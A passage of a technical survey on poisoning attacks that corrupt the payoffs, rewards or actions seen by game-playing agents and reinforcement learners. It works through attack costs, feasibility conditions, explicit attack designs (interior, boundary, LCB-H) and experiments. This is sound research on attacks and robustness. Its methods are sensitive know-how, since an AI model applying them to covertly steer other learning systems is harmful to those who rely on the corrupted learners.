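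M · (q′ − q, v′ − v) = (−Eq′, 0)

Each of the k entries of Eq′ is an average of numbers no larger than ρ, so the right side has length at most √k · ρ. The vector on the left that M multiplies can be at most 1/σ times as long, and therefore

‖q′ − q‖ ≤ √k · ρ / σ

The same limit holds for player 1. If the players use the standard confidence radius, the attacker can keep this distance below a tolerance η when each joint action that matters appears at least

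N ≥ 4b²k · log(H·|S|·|A|/δ) / (σ²η²)

times, with H = 1 and |S| = 1 for a one-shot game.

The bound assumes that the supports do not change. The used actions all keep positive probability if √k · ρ/σ is smaller than every positive probability in the target. The unused actions must still earn less than the value. Errors in the payoffs can raise what an unused action earns by ρ and lower the value by ρ, and the shift in the opponent's strategy can add up to bkρ/σ to the action's earnings, so a margin ι larger than (2 + bk/σ)ρ is enough.

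Abe and colleagues prove a version of this without explicit constants, starting from Wu and colleagues' uniqueness conditions. Every game with a unique equilibrium has some radius around it within which the equilibrium's support stays the same and its strategies change continuously. They also show that the payoffs of joint actions in which both players leave their supports do not have to be accurate, so the attacker needs no data on those joint actions.

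In two-by-two games, the errors can move each player's probability by up to 2ρ/|D|, and this limit is exact. The probability p = (d − c)/D is largest when the errors raise d − c by 2ρ and lower a − b by 2ρ, which leaves D unchanged. In ordinary matching pennies, where D is 4, the limit is 0.5ρ, while the general bound gives 0.71ρ.

The attacker can reduce the players' room for error by raising the stakes in the record, because that increases D. Suppose payoffs can range from −3 to 3, δ is 0.05, and the target is 0.6 for player 1 and 0.5 for player 2. The largest possible D is then 10, which the attacker reaches with averages of 2 and −2 in the first row and −3 and 3 in the second. The table gives the number of rounds of each joint action that keeps both probabilities within the tolerance:

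| Tolerance | Ordinary stakes (D = 4) | Highest stakes (D = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 3,944 | 632 |
| **0.05** | 15,776 | 2,525 |
| **0.01** | 394,383 | 63,102 |
| **0** | impossible | impossible |

A pure target in the same setting needed only 76 rounds of each joint action, but a mixed target can require less change to the data when the record is long enough. With 10,000 rounds of each joint action and averages of 1 and −1, the radius is 0.126, and a tolerance of 0.05 requires D to be at least 5.02. The smallest successful attack changes the averages by a total of 1.02, mostly by raising the payoff for tails against tails and lowering the payoff for tails against heads. This changes the recorded payoffs by a total of about 10,200, compared with 23,500 for making both players always show heads. The mixed target requires less change because it is closer to how the players would have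 behaved without the attack.

### Finding the cheapest robust attack

Relax and Perturb guarantees that the bordered matrix is invertible, so σ is positive, but it may be tiny. In the all-zero game with a half-and-half target, the algorithm adds matching pennies with stakes of at most λ. If the stakes are 0.0001, D is only 0.0004. With payoffs between −3 and 3, an attacker who wants a tolerance of 0.05 would then need about 1.6 trillion rounds of each joint action. The algorithm suits players who take the payoffs as exact, but against players who don't, the attacker has to keep σ well above zero.

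That requirement is the nonconvex constraint that Wu and colleagues designed the algorithm to avoid. Matching pennies shows why it is nonconvex. Swapping the signs of all four payoffs, so that player 1 wins when the coins differ, leaves the half-and-half equilibrium unchanged and σ at √2. But the average of the two versions is the all-zero game, in which σ is 0. A solver that relies on moving in a straight line between acceptable games can therefore fail.

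In two-by-two games, the attacker can avoid this difficulty by solving two linear programs. One requires D to be above some positive number, and the other requires it to be below the corresponding negative number. The attacker then uses the solution with the lower objective value. Once the sign of D is fixed, the tolerances are linear too. For example, when D is positive, p is at least 0.55 exactly when 0.45(d − c) is at least 0.55(a − b), and the attacker can subtract the worst-case errors from this inequality as for a pure target.

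Larger supports do not split into two cases like this. An attacker could solve the relaxed program, add a larger multiple of extended rock-paper-scissors, and check whether σ is now large enough. Another option is to take the bordered matrix W of a reference game with the same target and require

xᵀWᵀMx ≥ κ for every vector x of length 1

This is a convex constraint on the new payoffs, and it ensures that σ is at least κ divided by the largest singular value of W. Either approach can produce a working attack, but that attack may change the data much more than necessary.

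A related difficulty arises in inverse game theory, which reconstructs payoffs from observed strategies. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) studies how the set of payoffs that explain a pair of strategies changes when the strategies change slightly. In a zero-sum game, one matrix must satisfy both players' conditions, so a construction that works for separate payoff matrices fails. The proof instead holds one player's strategy fixed while adjusting the matrix for the other. An attacker who wanted to change a mixed target slightly would face the same problem, because an edit that corrects one player's probabilities can disturb the other's.

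### Targeting only the support

Wu and colleagues' future directions include attackers who care only about which actions the players use, or about only one of the two players. They call these extensions "non-trivial" because many strategy pairs then count as a success. This freedom helps an attacker who poisons data, because the set of games that meet the attacker's goal can then have nonzero volume.

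In a two-by-two game, both players mix exactly when a and d are each larger than both b and c, or each smaller than both. These conditions are inequalities, so the attacker can allow for the confidence radii as with a pure target. The ten-round record already nearly meets the first set. With radii of 0.5 in the heads column and 1 in the tails column and a margin of 0.1, a must exceed b by 1.6 but exceeds it by only 1.4, and d must exceed b by 2.1 but exceeds it by only 2. Lowering the one recorded payoff for heads against tails from −0.5 to −0.7 meets both requirements. Every plausible game then has a mixed equilibrium and no other.

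This gives the attacker very little control over how often the players use each action. Across the plausible games, player 1's probability of heads ranges from 0.26 to 0.98 and player 2's from 0.06 to 0.81. A regulator who wants some traffic on each of two roads might accept that, but a saboteur who wants a particular split would not.

In games with more actions, the attacker also has to keep the unused actions out of the equilibrium. For games in which one player has two actions and the other has more, Maiti and colleagues show that honest players need roughly 1/Δ² observations of each joint action to identify the support, where Δ is the gap between the value of the game and the payoff of the best unused action, scaled by a factor that depends on the payoffs. An attacker can choose payoffs that make this gap large and so needs less data. Maiti and colleagues leave a full treatment of larger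 games to future work.

If the attacker cares about only one player, there are more ways to install a pure target. To make player 1 show heads, for instance, the attacker can find the smallest Nash attack for each action of player 2 and use the smaller of the two. A mixed target for one player still requires exact ties, so the attacker needs a tolerance there too.

### Targeting the value

The value of a game is much less sensitive than its equilibrium strategies. If every payoff is within ρ of the designed game, the value is within ρ of the designed value, however small σ is. To make every plausible game worth at least w to player 1, the attacker can pick any strategy p for player 1 and require

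Σ pᵢ(R̂ᵢⱼ − ρᵢⱼ) ≥ w for every action j of player 2

where the sum runs over player 1's actions and R̂ now contains the edited averages. A similar condition with a strategy for player 2 sets an upper limit. Both are linear in the recorded payoffs, and the attacker needs neither a unique equilibrium nor an invertible matrix.

Changing what players believe about the value of a one-shot game need not change how they play it. In a Markov game, however, changing what they believe about a state's value can change their choices in earlier periods, as with the rich state. An attacker who wants players to avoid a state only has to make it look bad enough for one of them, and does not need to control their mixing probabilities there.

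The value the players expect is also different from what they will earn, because they go on to play the true game. In a two-by-two game with a mixed equilibrium (p°, q°) and value v°, player 1's average payoff from any strategies p and q is

v° + D(p − p°)(q − q°)

In ordinary matching pennies, player 1 wins an average of 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2) per round, where p and q are the two players' probabilities of playing heads. An attacker who wants player 1 to win an average of 0.04 per round could choose 0.6 for both probabilities. If each probability can be off by 0.05, player 1's actual average winnings can be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.09 per round.

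The formula also explains why honest players can need far fewer observations to find strategies whose payoff is within ε of the value than to find an ε-approximate equilibrium, as Maiti and colleagues prove. When both players are close to the true equilibrium, the error in the payoff is D times the product of two small errors, so it is much smaller than either. For ordinary matching pennies and ε = 0.01, their formulas give 25 and 2,500 observations, leaving out constants and logarithms. This advantage disappears when an attacker moves the players away from the true equilibrium, because an error in one probability is then multiplied by a distance that is no longer small.

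### Players whose choices vary smoothly

All of this assumes that players solve for a Nash equilibrium, in which a tiny payoff difference can decide whether they use an action at all. In some models, players instead get a small reward for randomness. In the standard version, described in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where u is the action's expected payoff and the temperature τ sets how much players value randomness. The result is called a quantal response equilibrium, and a zero-sum game always has exactly one.

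This removes the need for an invertibility condition. It also removes the obstacle of unequal supports when both players have the same number of actions, because every action has a positive probability. For example, with τ = 0.1, an attacker could make player 1 show heads 99% of the time while player 2 mixes half and half. The attacker only has to edit the averages so that heads earns 0.46 more than tails for player 1, whatever player 2 does.

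An exact target still fails if the plausible set has volume. For two actions per player, taking logarithms gives

τ · log(p / (1 − p)) = q(a − c) + (1 − q)(b − d)

and a similar equation for player 2. As with Nash equilibria, changing a alone breaks them. Exact pure targets become impossible too, since no action ever has probability 1. In a two-by-two game there are two equations for four payoffs, so many matrices produce the same behavior. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) studies this as a problem for observers who want to recover the payoffs from play. For an attacker who knows τ and how the players estimate the game, it means a choice of matrices, from which they can take the cheapest.

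Small errors do less damage, however. With two actions per player, an error of ρ in the payoffs moves each probability by at most about 0.6ρ/τ, no matter how small the stakes are. In matching pennies with stakes of 0.01, the error of 0.1 moves both Nash probabilities from 0.5 to 0.143. With τ = 0.1, the same error moves player 1's probability of heads to 0.573 and player 2's to 0.354.

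## Limits on poisoning a single learner in episodic reinforcement learning

The attacks described so far alter a dataset that is already complete. An attacker can also interfere during learning, and the limits of such attacks are clearest for a single learner without opponents.

In episodic reinforcement learning, a learner improves by trial and error over T episodes of H periods each. Its environment, a Markov decision process, is a Markov game with one player, whose payoffs are usually called rewards. The learner doesn't know the average rewards or the chances of moving between states. A good learner's regret is at most on the order of √T, so its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero as T grows.

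*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sits between the learner and the environment. The attacker can replace the action on its way to the environment, the reward on its way back, or both. In one example, a program coordinates drones against poachers, who might change what the drones do or falsify what they report.

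### Why attacking during learning can be cheaper

An attacker who poisons data during learning must act immediately and cannot revise earlier changes, unlike one who edits a finished record. But the learner's choices determine which data come next, which helps the attacker because the learner stops trying actions that look bad.

Suppose each episode has a single period with two actions that pay 0.3 and 0.7 on average, and the attacker wants the learner to choose the first. Whenever the learner chooses the second, the attacker reports a reward of 0, so the first action appears better by 0.3. If the learner's expected regret over T episodes is at most 5√T in any such environment, it chooses the second action at most 5√T/0.3 times on average. That is about 1,700 times in 10,000 episodes and 17,000 times in a million. The attacker changes the reward by about 0.7 each time, so the total change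 is at most about 1,200 and 12,000, respectively.

Suppose instead that the attacker receives a finished record with equal numbers of both actions, and the learner uses plain averages. To pull the second action's average reward below 0.3, the attacker must change rewards by a total of just over 2,000 for a record of 10,000 rounds, and just over 200,000 for a million rounds. The million-round record already contains half a million rounds of the unwanted action, whereas a learner attacked during learning would mostly have stopped choosing it.

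Nearly all the attacks below rely on the same calculation. If each departure from the target adds at least a fixed margin to the learner's regret in the environment it appears to face, the number of departures is at most the total regret divided by that margin. An attacker therefore needs less poisoning to steer a learner that learns faster.

Rangi and colleagues count an attack as successful if, in every state and period, the target policy appears strictly better than any policy that departs from it there. The attack cost is the sum of all absolute changes to rewards plus the number of replaced actions. This cost counts as low if it grows more slowly than T.

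They also require the attacker not to change the target action or its reward. After a successful attack, the learner takes the target action almost every time, so even a small change to its reward each time would add up to a total change proportional to T.

### When bounded rewards leave no room

Suppose that all rewards, including reported ones, must lie between 0 and 1. Rangi and colleagues show with a small example that changing only rewards can then fail. There are two states and two periods. Staying keeps the learner in the same state, and moving takes it to the other one. The average rewards are:

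| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 0.25 | 1 |
| **State 2** | 0.6 | 1 |

The best policy is to move in both periods, but the attacker wants the learner always to stay. From state 1, always staying earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The learner could instead move once and then stay in state 2, where staying pays 0.6. The attacker is not allowed to change that 0.6 because staying is the target action. To make always staying look best, the attacker would have to report a reward below −0.1 for the move, but the lowest reward it can report is 0.

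More generally, if the attacker reports 0 for every departure, the target looks best only if following it from each state earns more than departing once and then following it from the next state. With one period there is no later reward, so any target action with a positive average reward beats 0. With more periods, the bound can become a bigger obstacle. If the example lasted ten periods, always staying in state 1 would earn 2.5, while moving once and then staying in state 2 would earn at least 5.4. The attacker would need to report a reward below −2.9 for the move.

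Changing only actions fails in the same example for another reason. When the learner tries to move from state 1, the attacker can either allow the move, so that the learner earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, or make it stay, so that it earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the same as with the target. The attacker can't do better than this tie, because staying is the worst action the learner could take in state 1.

### Changing rewards and actions together

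An attacker who can change both the learner's actions and its rewards always succeeds, provided the target action has a positive average reward in every state. Whenever the learner chooses a different action, the attacker replaces it with the target action and reports a reward of 0. The learner therefore reaches no better state by deviating, and it loses the reward that the target action would have given.

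In the example, a learner that tries to move from state 1 in the first period stays there, sees a reward of 0, and can earn 0.25 in the second period, compared with 0.5 for following the target. The smallest loss from any departure is 0.25, the lowest average reward of a target action. If the learner's regret is at most 5√T, it departs from the target at most 2,000 times in 10,000 episodes (20,000 choices) and at most 20,000 times in a million episodes (2 million choices). Each departure adds at most 2 to the attack cost, 1 for the reward and 1 for the action, so the attack cost is of order √T.

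The attacker needs to know which action the target policy prescribes in the current state, but not the average rewards or how the states are connected. They also don't need to know which learning algorithm they are attacking, as long as its regret grows slowly enough.

Rangi and colleagues prove that no attack can work on every learner with regret of order √T if its changes add up to substantially less than √T. Their argument uses one robust algorithm, BARBAR-RL, whose regret is of order √T + C² when the attacker's changes add up to C. If C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T, so the learner still comes close to the best policy in the true environment and cannot be following a worse target policy in nearly every episode. This limit comes from the hardest learner to attack, and much smaller changes can be enough against others.

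### When rewards have no bounds

If the attacker can report any number as a reward, changing rewards is enough. In the two-state example, an attacker who knows the environment can report −0.1 − ε, for any ε > 0, for moving from state 1 in the first period. This makes moving and then staying worth 0.5 − ε, which is less than the target's 0.5.

In general, the reported reward for a departure is the target's value from the current state, minus its expected value from the next state, minus ε. This cancels whatever the learner could gain later by reaching a better state.

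An attacker who doesn't know the environment can estimate the average rewards from the true rewards, which they see before changing them. Rangi and colleagues avoid estimating the chances of moving between states by assuming the worst about them. In period h, the attacker reports

(target action's reward) − ε − (H − h) · (highest average reward − lowest average reward)

with a cautious estimate for each quantity. The last term covers the case in which a departure leads to the best rewards in every remaining period, while the target leads to the worst. Once the estimates are accurate, the formula gives 0.25 − ε − 0.75 = −0.5 − ε for the move in the example. The attacker lowers the reward by 0.4 more than necessary but doesn't need to know where the move leads.

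The total cost is still of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. A larger ε makes departures rarer, but each one adds more to the cost. The attacker only needs to know in advance how noisy the rewards are and a range that contains their averages.

The attack does not need unbounded rewards. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a departure from the target policy can gain the learner at most H − 1 in later periods, so an attacker who knows the environment never has to report a reward below −(H − 1) − ε. In the bounded case, the requirement that reported rewards stay in the same range as true ones stops the attacker. A learner that rejects rewards outside this range therefore has some protection.

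### Changing actions in an unknown environment

In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2021) study which targets remain possible for an attacker who can change only actions. They begin with a simple attack that sends the environment the best action when the learner picks the target action, and vice versa. The learner comes to prefer the target action, but the attacker has to keep swapping the two in almost every period, and the learner still earns as much as it would have without the attack.

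An attack that makes few changes has to leave the target action unchanged and make other actions look worse. Liu and Lai therefore assume that in every state and period, at least one action is strictly worse than the target action if the learner follows the target policy afterwards. The two-state example violates this assumption in state 1.

Under this assumption, action poisoning is useful only if some states have three or more actions. If every state has only two, the strictly worse action must be the alternative to the target action. The target action is then the better one in every state, so the target policy is already optimal and no attack is needed.

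Suppose an episode has one period and three actions, which pay 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the target is the action that pays 0.5. Whenever the learner picks another action, the attacker carries out the one that pays 0.2. Both alternatives then appear to pay 0.2, so the target looks best by 0.3. In longer episodes, the attacker substitutes the action whose value is lowest, again assuming the learner follows the target afterwards.

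An attacker who doesn't know the environment has to find out which action that is. In Liu and Lai's attack, called LCB-H, the attacker responds to a departure in one of two ways:

- With probability 1 − 1/H, they carry out the target action.
- With probability 1/H, they carry out the alternative with the lowest plausible value, given the data so far.

The attacker judges an alternative by the rewards that follow it when the target is carried out for the rest of the episode. Another substitution later in the episode spoils that measurement, so substitutions have to be rare. To make up for the spoiled episodes, the attacker gives extra weight to the usable ones. If the attacker makes a substitution with probability 1/H at each step of an H-step episode, this weight never exceeds e, about 2.72, and the estimates stay reasonably stable.

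The attack cost is at most roughly H/Δ times the learner's regret, plus a term that grows like log T for finding the worst actions. Here Δ is the smallest difference in value between a target action and the worst action in the same state. Because the attacker's substitutions change over time, the learner faces a changing environment, so the theorem needs the stronger assumption that the learner does almost as well as the best policy for each episode, not just the best fixed policy.

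Liu and Lai prove without this assumption that the attack cost against UCB-H, a popular algorithm, grows only like log T. The √T limit applies to attacks that must also defeat robust learners, so the two results are consistent.

The experiments ran LCB-H against three learning algorithms in a ring of ten positions, with five actions, ten periods per episode and a billion episodes. Both the attack cost and the number of departures grew like log T, and not knowing the environment made little difference. These results are more encouraging for an attacker than the theorem, because the general bound guarantees nothing at this length. Average rewards in the ring lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so Δ is at most 0.6, and the logarithmic term in the bound then exceeds the 10 billion choices in the experiment.

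### An exact condition for cheap reward poisoning

Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker who changes only rewards cannot reach some targets, but they don't give a general way to recognize those targets. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for linear Markov decision processes. In these environments, as in the earlier work on imitation, rewards and the chances of moving to each next state depend linearly on features of each combination of state and action. With d features, the average reward is φ(s, a) · θ, where φ(s, a) is the list of features and θ is a list of d weights. An ordinary table of rewards is the special case with a separate feature for each combination.

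The test looks for false reward weights θ† for each period that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

1. In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's Q value exceeds that of every other action by at least ε.
2. In those states, the target action's reward stays the same.
3. The weights in each period have length at most √d.

This is a convex program, which standard software can solve. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that an attack that needs little data corruption exists against every learner with sublinear regret if and only if the largest possible margin, ε\*, is positive.

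One direction follows from the earlier calculation. If ε\* is positive, the attacker reports the false rewards whenever the learner departs from the target, and changes no rewards when the learner follows it. The number of departures is at most the regret divided by ε\*.

For the other direction, it is enough to find one learner that resists. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use a version of LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that fits linear weights to the rewards it has seen and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose an attack that changed the rewards very little in total made this learner follow the target in nearly every episode. Nearly all of its data would then come from target actions with almost unchanged rewards, so its estimates for those actions would be almost correct. Since it keeps choosing the target actions, its fitted weights must value them at least as highly as the alternatives.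 These weights would meet the conditions of the test with a margin of at least zero, which is impossible if ε\* is negative. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also count the borderline case ε\* = 0 as safe, because no false rewards could make the target strictly better.

A case with one period and one feature shows how features can protect a learner. Suppose the feature is 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the alternative, and the true weight is 0.8, so the rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. If the attacker keeps the target's reward at 0.4, the weight must be 0.8 and the alternative's reward must stay at 0.8, so ε\* is −0.4. Reporting 0 every time the learner tried the alternative would add only a few false rewards, which would hardly affect a weight fitted mostly to the target's rewards. The learner would keep predicting about 0.8 for the alternative and going back to it.

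Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such environments intrinsically robust, but the protection depends on the learner using the features. A learner that kept a separate average for each action would accept the reports of 0 and settle on the target. A negative ε\* therefore means that at least one standard learner resists every small-scale attack, though others may not.

### The two-state example again

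Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that ε\* is −0.1 in Rangi and colleagues' example, which matches 0.5 − 0.6. This value requires two further assumptions.

Reported rewards must lie between 0 and 1, but the third condition limits only the length of the weights, which can be as much as 2 in this example. Under that condition alone, the attacker could report a reward of −1 for moving, and ε\* would be positive.

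Some episodes must also start in state 2. If they all started in state 1, a learner following the target would never see state 2, and the attacker could also lower the reward for staying there. This would take little poisoning, since the learner would rarely go there. Moving from state 1 would then appear to earn 0 in total, and ε\* would be 0.25. Rangi and colleagues' rule against tampering with the target action in any state is therefore stricter than it needs to be to keep the amount of poisoning small.

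### Testing the condition

An attacker who doesn't know the environment can't run the test directly. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues propose a two-stage attack. For roughly the first √T episodes, the attacker uses false rewards to steer the learner towards the target and records the true rewards. The attacker then uses these data to estimate how much the learner would gain from each departure from the target, and sets a penalty that outweighs the gain. The amount of poisoning grows like T^(3/4), under several assumptions about the learner and about which states the attacker has enough data on. If the attack's checks fail, a different attack may still work.

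In their experiments, they trained a program to describe each of three standard control tasks with linear features. Training involves chance, so different runs and stopping points gave different features for the same task, some with a positive ε\* and some with a negative one. For each task, they collected 100 versions with a positive ε\* and 100 with a negative one, and attacked a learner in each version for up to 20,000 episodes. In Half-Cheetah, for example, a simulated robot is meant to run forwards, and the attacker wants it to run backwards.

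| Task | Learner adopted the attacker's behavior when ε\* was positive | Learner did not adopt it when ε\* was negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Half-Cheetah** | 100% | 91% |
| **MountainCar** | 98% | 88% |
| **Pendulum** | 97% | 93% |

The test predicted the outcome well, even though the tasks are not linear. The results suggest that robustness depends partly on the features, since the same task could be vulnerable with one set and robust with another. Some of the apparent robustness may instead come from poor features, because a learner that has them may be slow to learn anything, including what the attacker wants.

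The test is less reliable when ε\* is near zero. In artificial environments with ε\* between −0.1 and 0.1, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the reward weights reduced the test's accuracy from 98% to 60%. Accuracy stayed at 98% or above when ε\* was farther from zero. Even small errors in the features often changed the sign of ε\*.

### What depends on having one learner

Dividing regret by a margin works only if the margin is constant. An attacker can arrange this for a single learner, because the altered environment does not react to what the learner has learned. In a game, a player's loss from leaving the target can depend on what the other players do, and they are still learning. Attacks on several learners therefore need a target that stays attractive to each player while the others experiment.

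The calculation also needs a pure target, because a mixed target requires ties between actions, which make the margin zero. This restricts the attacker little when there is a single learner, which always has a deterministic best policy. If the attacker wanted a single learner to choose each of two actions half the time and gave both the same reward, the learner could choose the same one every time without regret.

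The negative results also apply to games, because a two-player game in which the second player has only one action is a single-learner problem for the first player. The two-state example is then a zero-sum Markov game. In that game, an attacker cannot make player 1 always stay if it can change only rewards, within the same bounds, and must leave the target's rewards unchanged.

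## Poisoning several players while they learn

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) makes each player's target action better than every alternative by a fixed amount, whatever the other players do, so that it stays attractive while they experiment.

They use the model described earlier, in which the attacker sets the payoffs before each round and incurs a cost only for changes to the payoffs of the joint action the players take. There are M players and T rounds, and each player's regret grows more slowly than T.

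### A fixed game in which the target is dominant

The simplest attack, which Ma and colleagues call the interior design, works when the target's payoffs lie at least ρ inside the allowed range for every player. (In this section, ρ is this distance, not a confidence radius.) Ma and colleagues write the game in losses. In terms of payoffs, if d players choose their target action, player i receives

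(target's payoff) + (1 − d/M) · ρ if player i chose the target action

(target's payoff) − (d/M) · ρ otherwise

where the target's payoff is what player i gets in the original game when everyone follows the target.

Suppose that k of the other players follow the target. If player i does too, then d = k + 1; if not, d = k. Following the target is therefore better by

(1 − (k + 1)/M) · ρ + (k/M) · ρ = (1 − 1/M) · ρ

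The number k cancels out, so the margin is the same however the others are experimenting.

In matching pennies with payoffs between −3 and 3 and heads against heads as the target, ρ can be as large as 2. Player 1's payoffs then become:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1 | 2 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 0 | 1 |

Each player now loses exactly 1 by showing tails. The game is also still zero-sum, because the formula's bonuses and penalties always cancel out.

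When everyone follows the target, d equals M and the payoffs are unchanged, so the attacker incurs no cost. Other rounds are rare because each player's expected number of departures is again their expected regret divided by the margin. If each player's regret is at most 5√T, the two players in this example together depart at most 10√T times on average, or 10,000 times in a million rounds. The cost of each such round is bounded, so the total cost also grows like √T.

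The formula uses only the target's payoffs and the allowed range. An attacker could therefore use it without knowing the rest of the original game, although the model assumes full knowledge.

Ma and colleagues test the attack on the volunteer's dilemma. If at least one player volunteers, everyone who doesn't gains 1 and the volunteers get 0. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses 10. The attacker, here perhaps a well-meaning one, wants all three players to volunteer. With ρ = 1, each player's payoffs change as follows:

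| | No other volunteers | One other | Two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volunteer, original** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Volunteer, altered** | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| **Decline, original** | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| **Decline, altered** | −10 | −0.33 | −0.67 |

The formula would raise the payoff of −10 to 0, but Ma and colleagues don't change a payoff that already favors the target more strongly than the formula's value would, so the −10 stays. Volunteering is now better than not volunteering by at least 2/3 in every column.

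The players used EXP3.P, a standard algorithm for learners who see only their own results. In runs of 10,000 rounds, all three volunteered 60% of the time, and the cost averaged 0.98 per round. In runs of 10 million rounds, all three volunteered 98% of the time, and the average cost fell to 0.05 per round. The total cost therefore rose about 50-fold while the number of rounds rose 1,000-fold.

### Targets at the edge of the payoff range

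Suppose the attacker wants player 1 to play rock and player 2 to play paper in rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 then gets −1, the lowest possible payoff, so the attacker can't make player 1's other actions look worse than rock. The attacker has to raise player 1's payoff for this pair of actions instead, and does so in nearly every round.

The boundary design keeps the total cost sublinear by shrinking this change over time. It blends two games. The first comes from the interior formula, with 0 in place of the target's payoffs. In the second, every joint action pays what the target originally paid. In round t, the first game has weight

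wₜ = t^(α + ε − 1)

where the players' regret grows like T^α and the attacker chooses ε. With α = 1/2 and ε = 0.3, the weight is t^(−0.2):

| Round | Weight of the first game | Player 1's payoff for the target | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **1,000** | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.13 |
| **10 million** | 0.04 | −0.96 | 0.02 |

The weight must fall towards zero so that the changes to the target's payoff add up slowly. But it must not fall too fast, because the sum of the margins has to grow faster than the players' regret. Otherwise the players could leave the target often and still meet their regret guarantee. A larger ε produces more target play but requires larger changes in the target rounds. In theory, the total change to the payoffs grows most slowly at ε = 1/4, like T^(3/4). In the experiments, it was lowest between 0.3 and 0.4.

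A round of rock-paper-scissors can't have a fractional result such as 0.96, so Ma and colleagues also propose a discrete design. The attacker reports only wins and losses, chosen at random with probabilities that make them average to the intended value. By round 10 million, player 1 loses 97% to 99% of the time, whatever either player shows. Both players can also lose the same round. Ma and colleagues intend this version to be harder to notice, but it depends on the players seeing only their own results, because anyone who saw both hands would soon notice rock losing to scissors.

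The table gives the share of rounds in which the players followed the target, with the average cost per round in brackets:

| Game | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 85% (0.71) | 94% (0.28) | 98% (0.09) | 99% (0.03) |
| **Two farmers sharing a pasture** | 41% (9.4) | 77% (4.2) | 92% (1.4) | 98% (0.5) |
| **Rock-paper-scissors, boundary design** | 34% (1.7) | 60% (1.2) | 76% (0.73) | 88% (0.40) |
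| **Rock-paper-scissors, discrete design** | 35% (1.7) | 59% (1.2) | 75% (0.79) | 88% (0.41) |

The farmers have 16 actions each, which helps explain their slow start. Restricting the attacker to wins and losses made almost no difference.

### Markov games and control over actions

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) extends the limits for single learners to Markov games with several players. The attacker can change the players' actions, their rewards, or both.

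Changing only the players' actions can fail even in a game with one state and one period. Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.1 if neither does. The attacker wants both to defect. That outcome gives both players their lowest reward, so whatever actions the attacker substitutes when someone cooperates, both players get at least as much as they would if both defected.

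The example for rewards has two periods and three states. Both players always receive the same reward, and the target is for both to defect in every state. In the first period, joint defection pays 0.2 and leads to a poor state 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. Any other joint action reverses those chances. In the second period, joint defection pays 0.1 in the poor state and 0.9 in the good one.

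Following the target therefore earns an average of 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.38. A player who cooperates once and then returns to the target earns an average of 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.82 in the second period alone. To make this worse than following the target, the attacker would have to report a reward below −0.44 for cooperating, but rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

The combined attack on a single learner also works on several, provided the target gives every player a positive average reward in every state. Whenever a player departs from the target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0 to that player. The target joint action is always the one carried out, so no player's choice affects the next state or anyone else's reward. Each player in effect faces a separate single-learner problem, and the other players' experiments don't interfere with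 it.

If m players each have regret of at most R, the expected cost is at most 2mR/r, where r is the lowest average reward that the target gives any player in any state. In the example, r is 0.1 and the limit is 40R. As with a single learner, the attacker needs to know only the target policy.

The power to override players' actions goes well beyond data poisoning. Because the attacker overrides every action that departs from the target joint action, the target is played from the first round. The players take time to learn to choose it themselves, after which the attacker no longer has to intervene.

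Knowing the game helps an attacker tell whether a weaker attack, which changes only actions or only rewards, would be enough. Changing only actions can work if every state has some joint action that is worse than the target for all players. With two players, the attacker carries out this worse joint action with probability 1/4 if one player deviates from the target and 1/2 if both do, and otherwise carries out the target. Each player's deviation therefore adds 1/4 to the probability of the worse joint action, whatever the other player does. Changing only rewards works if the target's rewards are high enough to leave room for a penalty that outweighs anything a player could gain later.

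An attacker may also have a goal, such as making one of three can-collecting robots earn as much as possible, without knowing which policy achieves it. In Liu and Lai's attack, the attacker first explores for τ episodes, carrying out the joint actions they want to test and reporting a reward of 1 to every player, so the players learn nothing about the game from their rewards. The attacker then installs the best policy found.

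Exploring for τ episodes has a cost proportional to τ and leaves an error of about 1/√τ in each later episode, which adds up to about K/√τ over K episodes. The two balance when τ is about K^(2/3), or 10,000 episodes out of a million. Against V-learning, in which each player learns separately, both the attack cost and the attacker's shortfall then grow like K^(2/3). If the attacker knew the target policy from the start, the attack cost would grow only like √K.

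### Payments that players really receive

An outsider can also influence a game openly by paying the players. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first appeared in 2004) studies an outsider who promises payments for certain joint actions but can't fine anybody. The players know the game, trust the promise, and never choose a dominated action, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

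In their example, two users choose between a fast service and a slow one. A user alone on the fast service gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. Sharing halves these payoffs. The outsider wants user 1 on the fast service and user 2 on the slow one. The outsider promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now dominant for user 1 and slow is dominant for user 2, so they choose different services and the outsider pays nothing.

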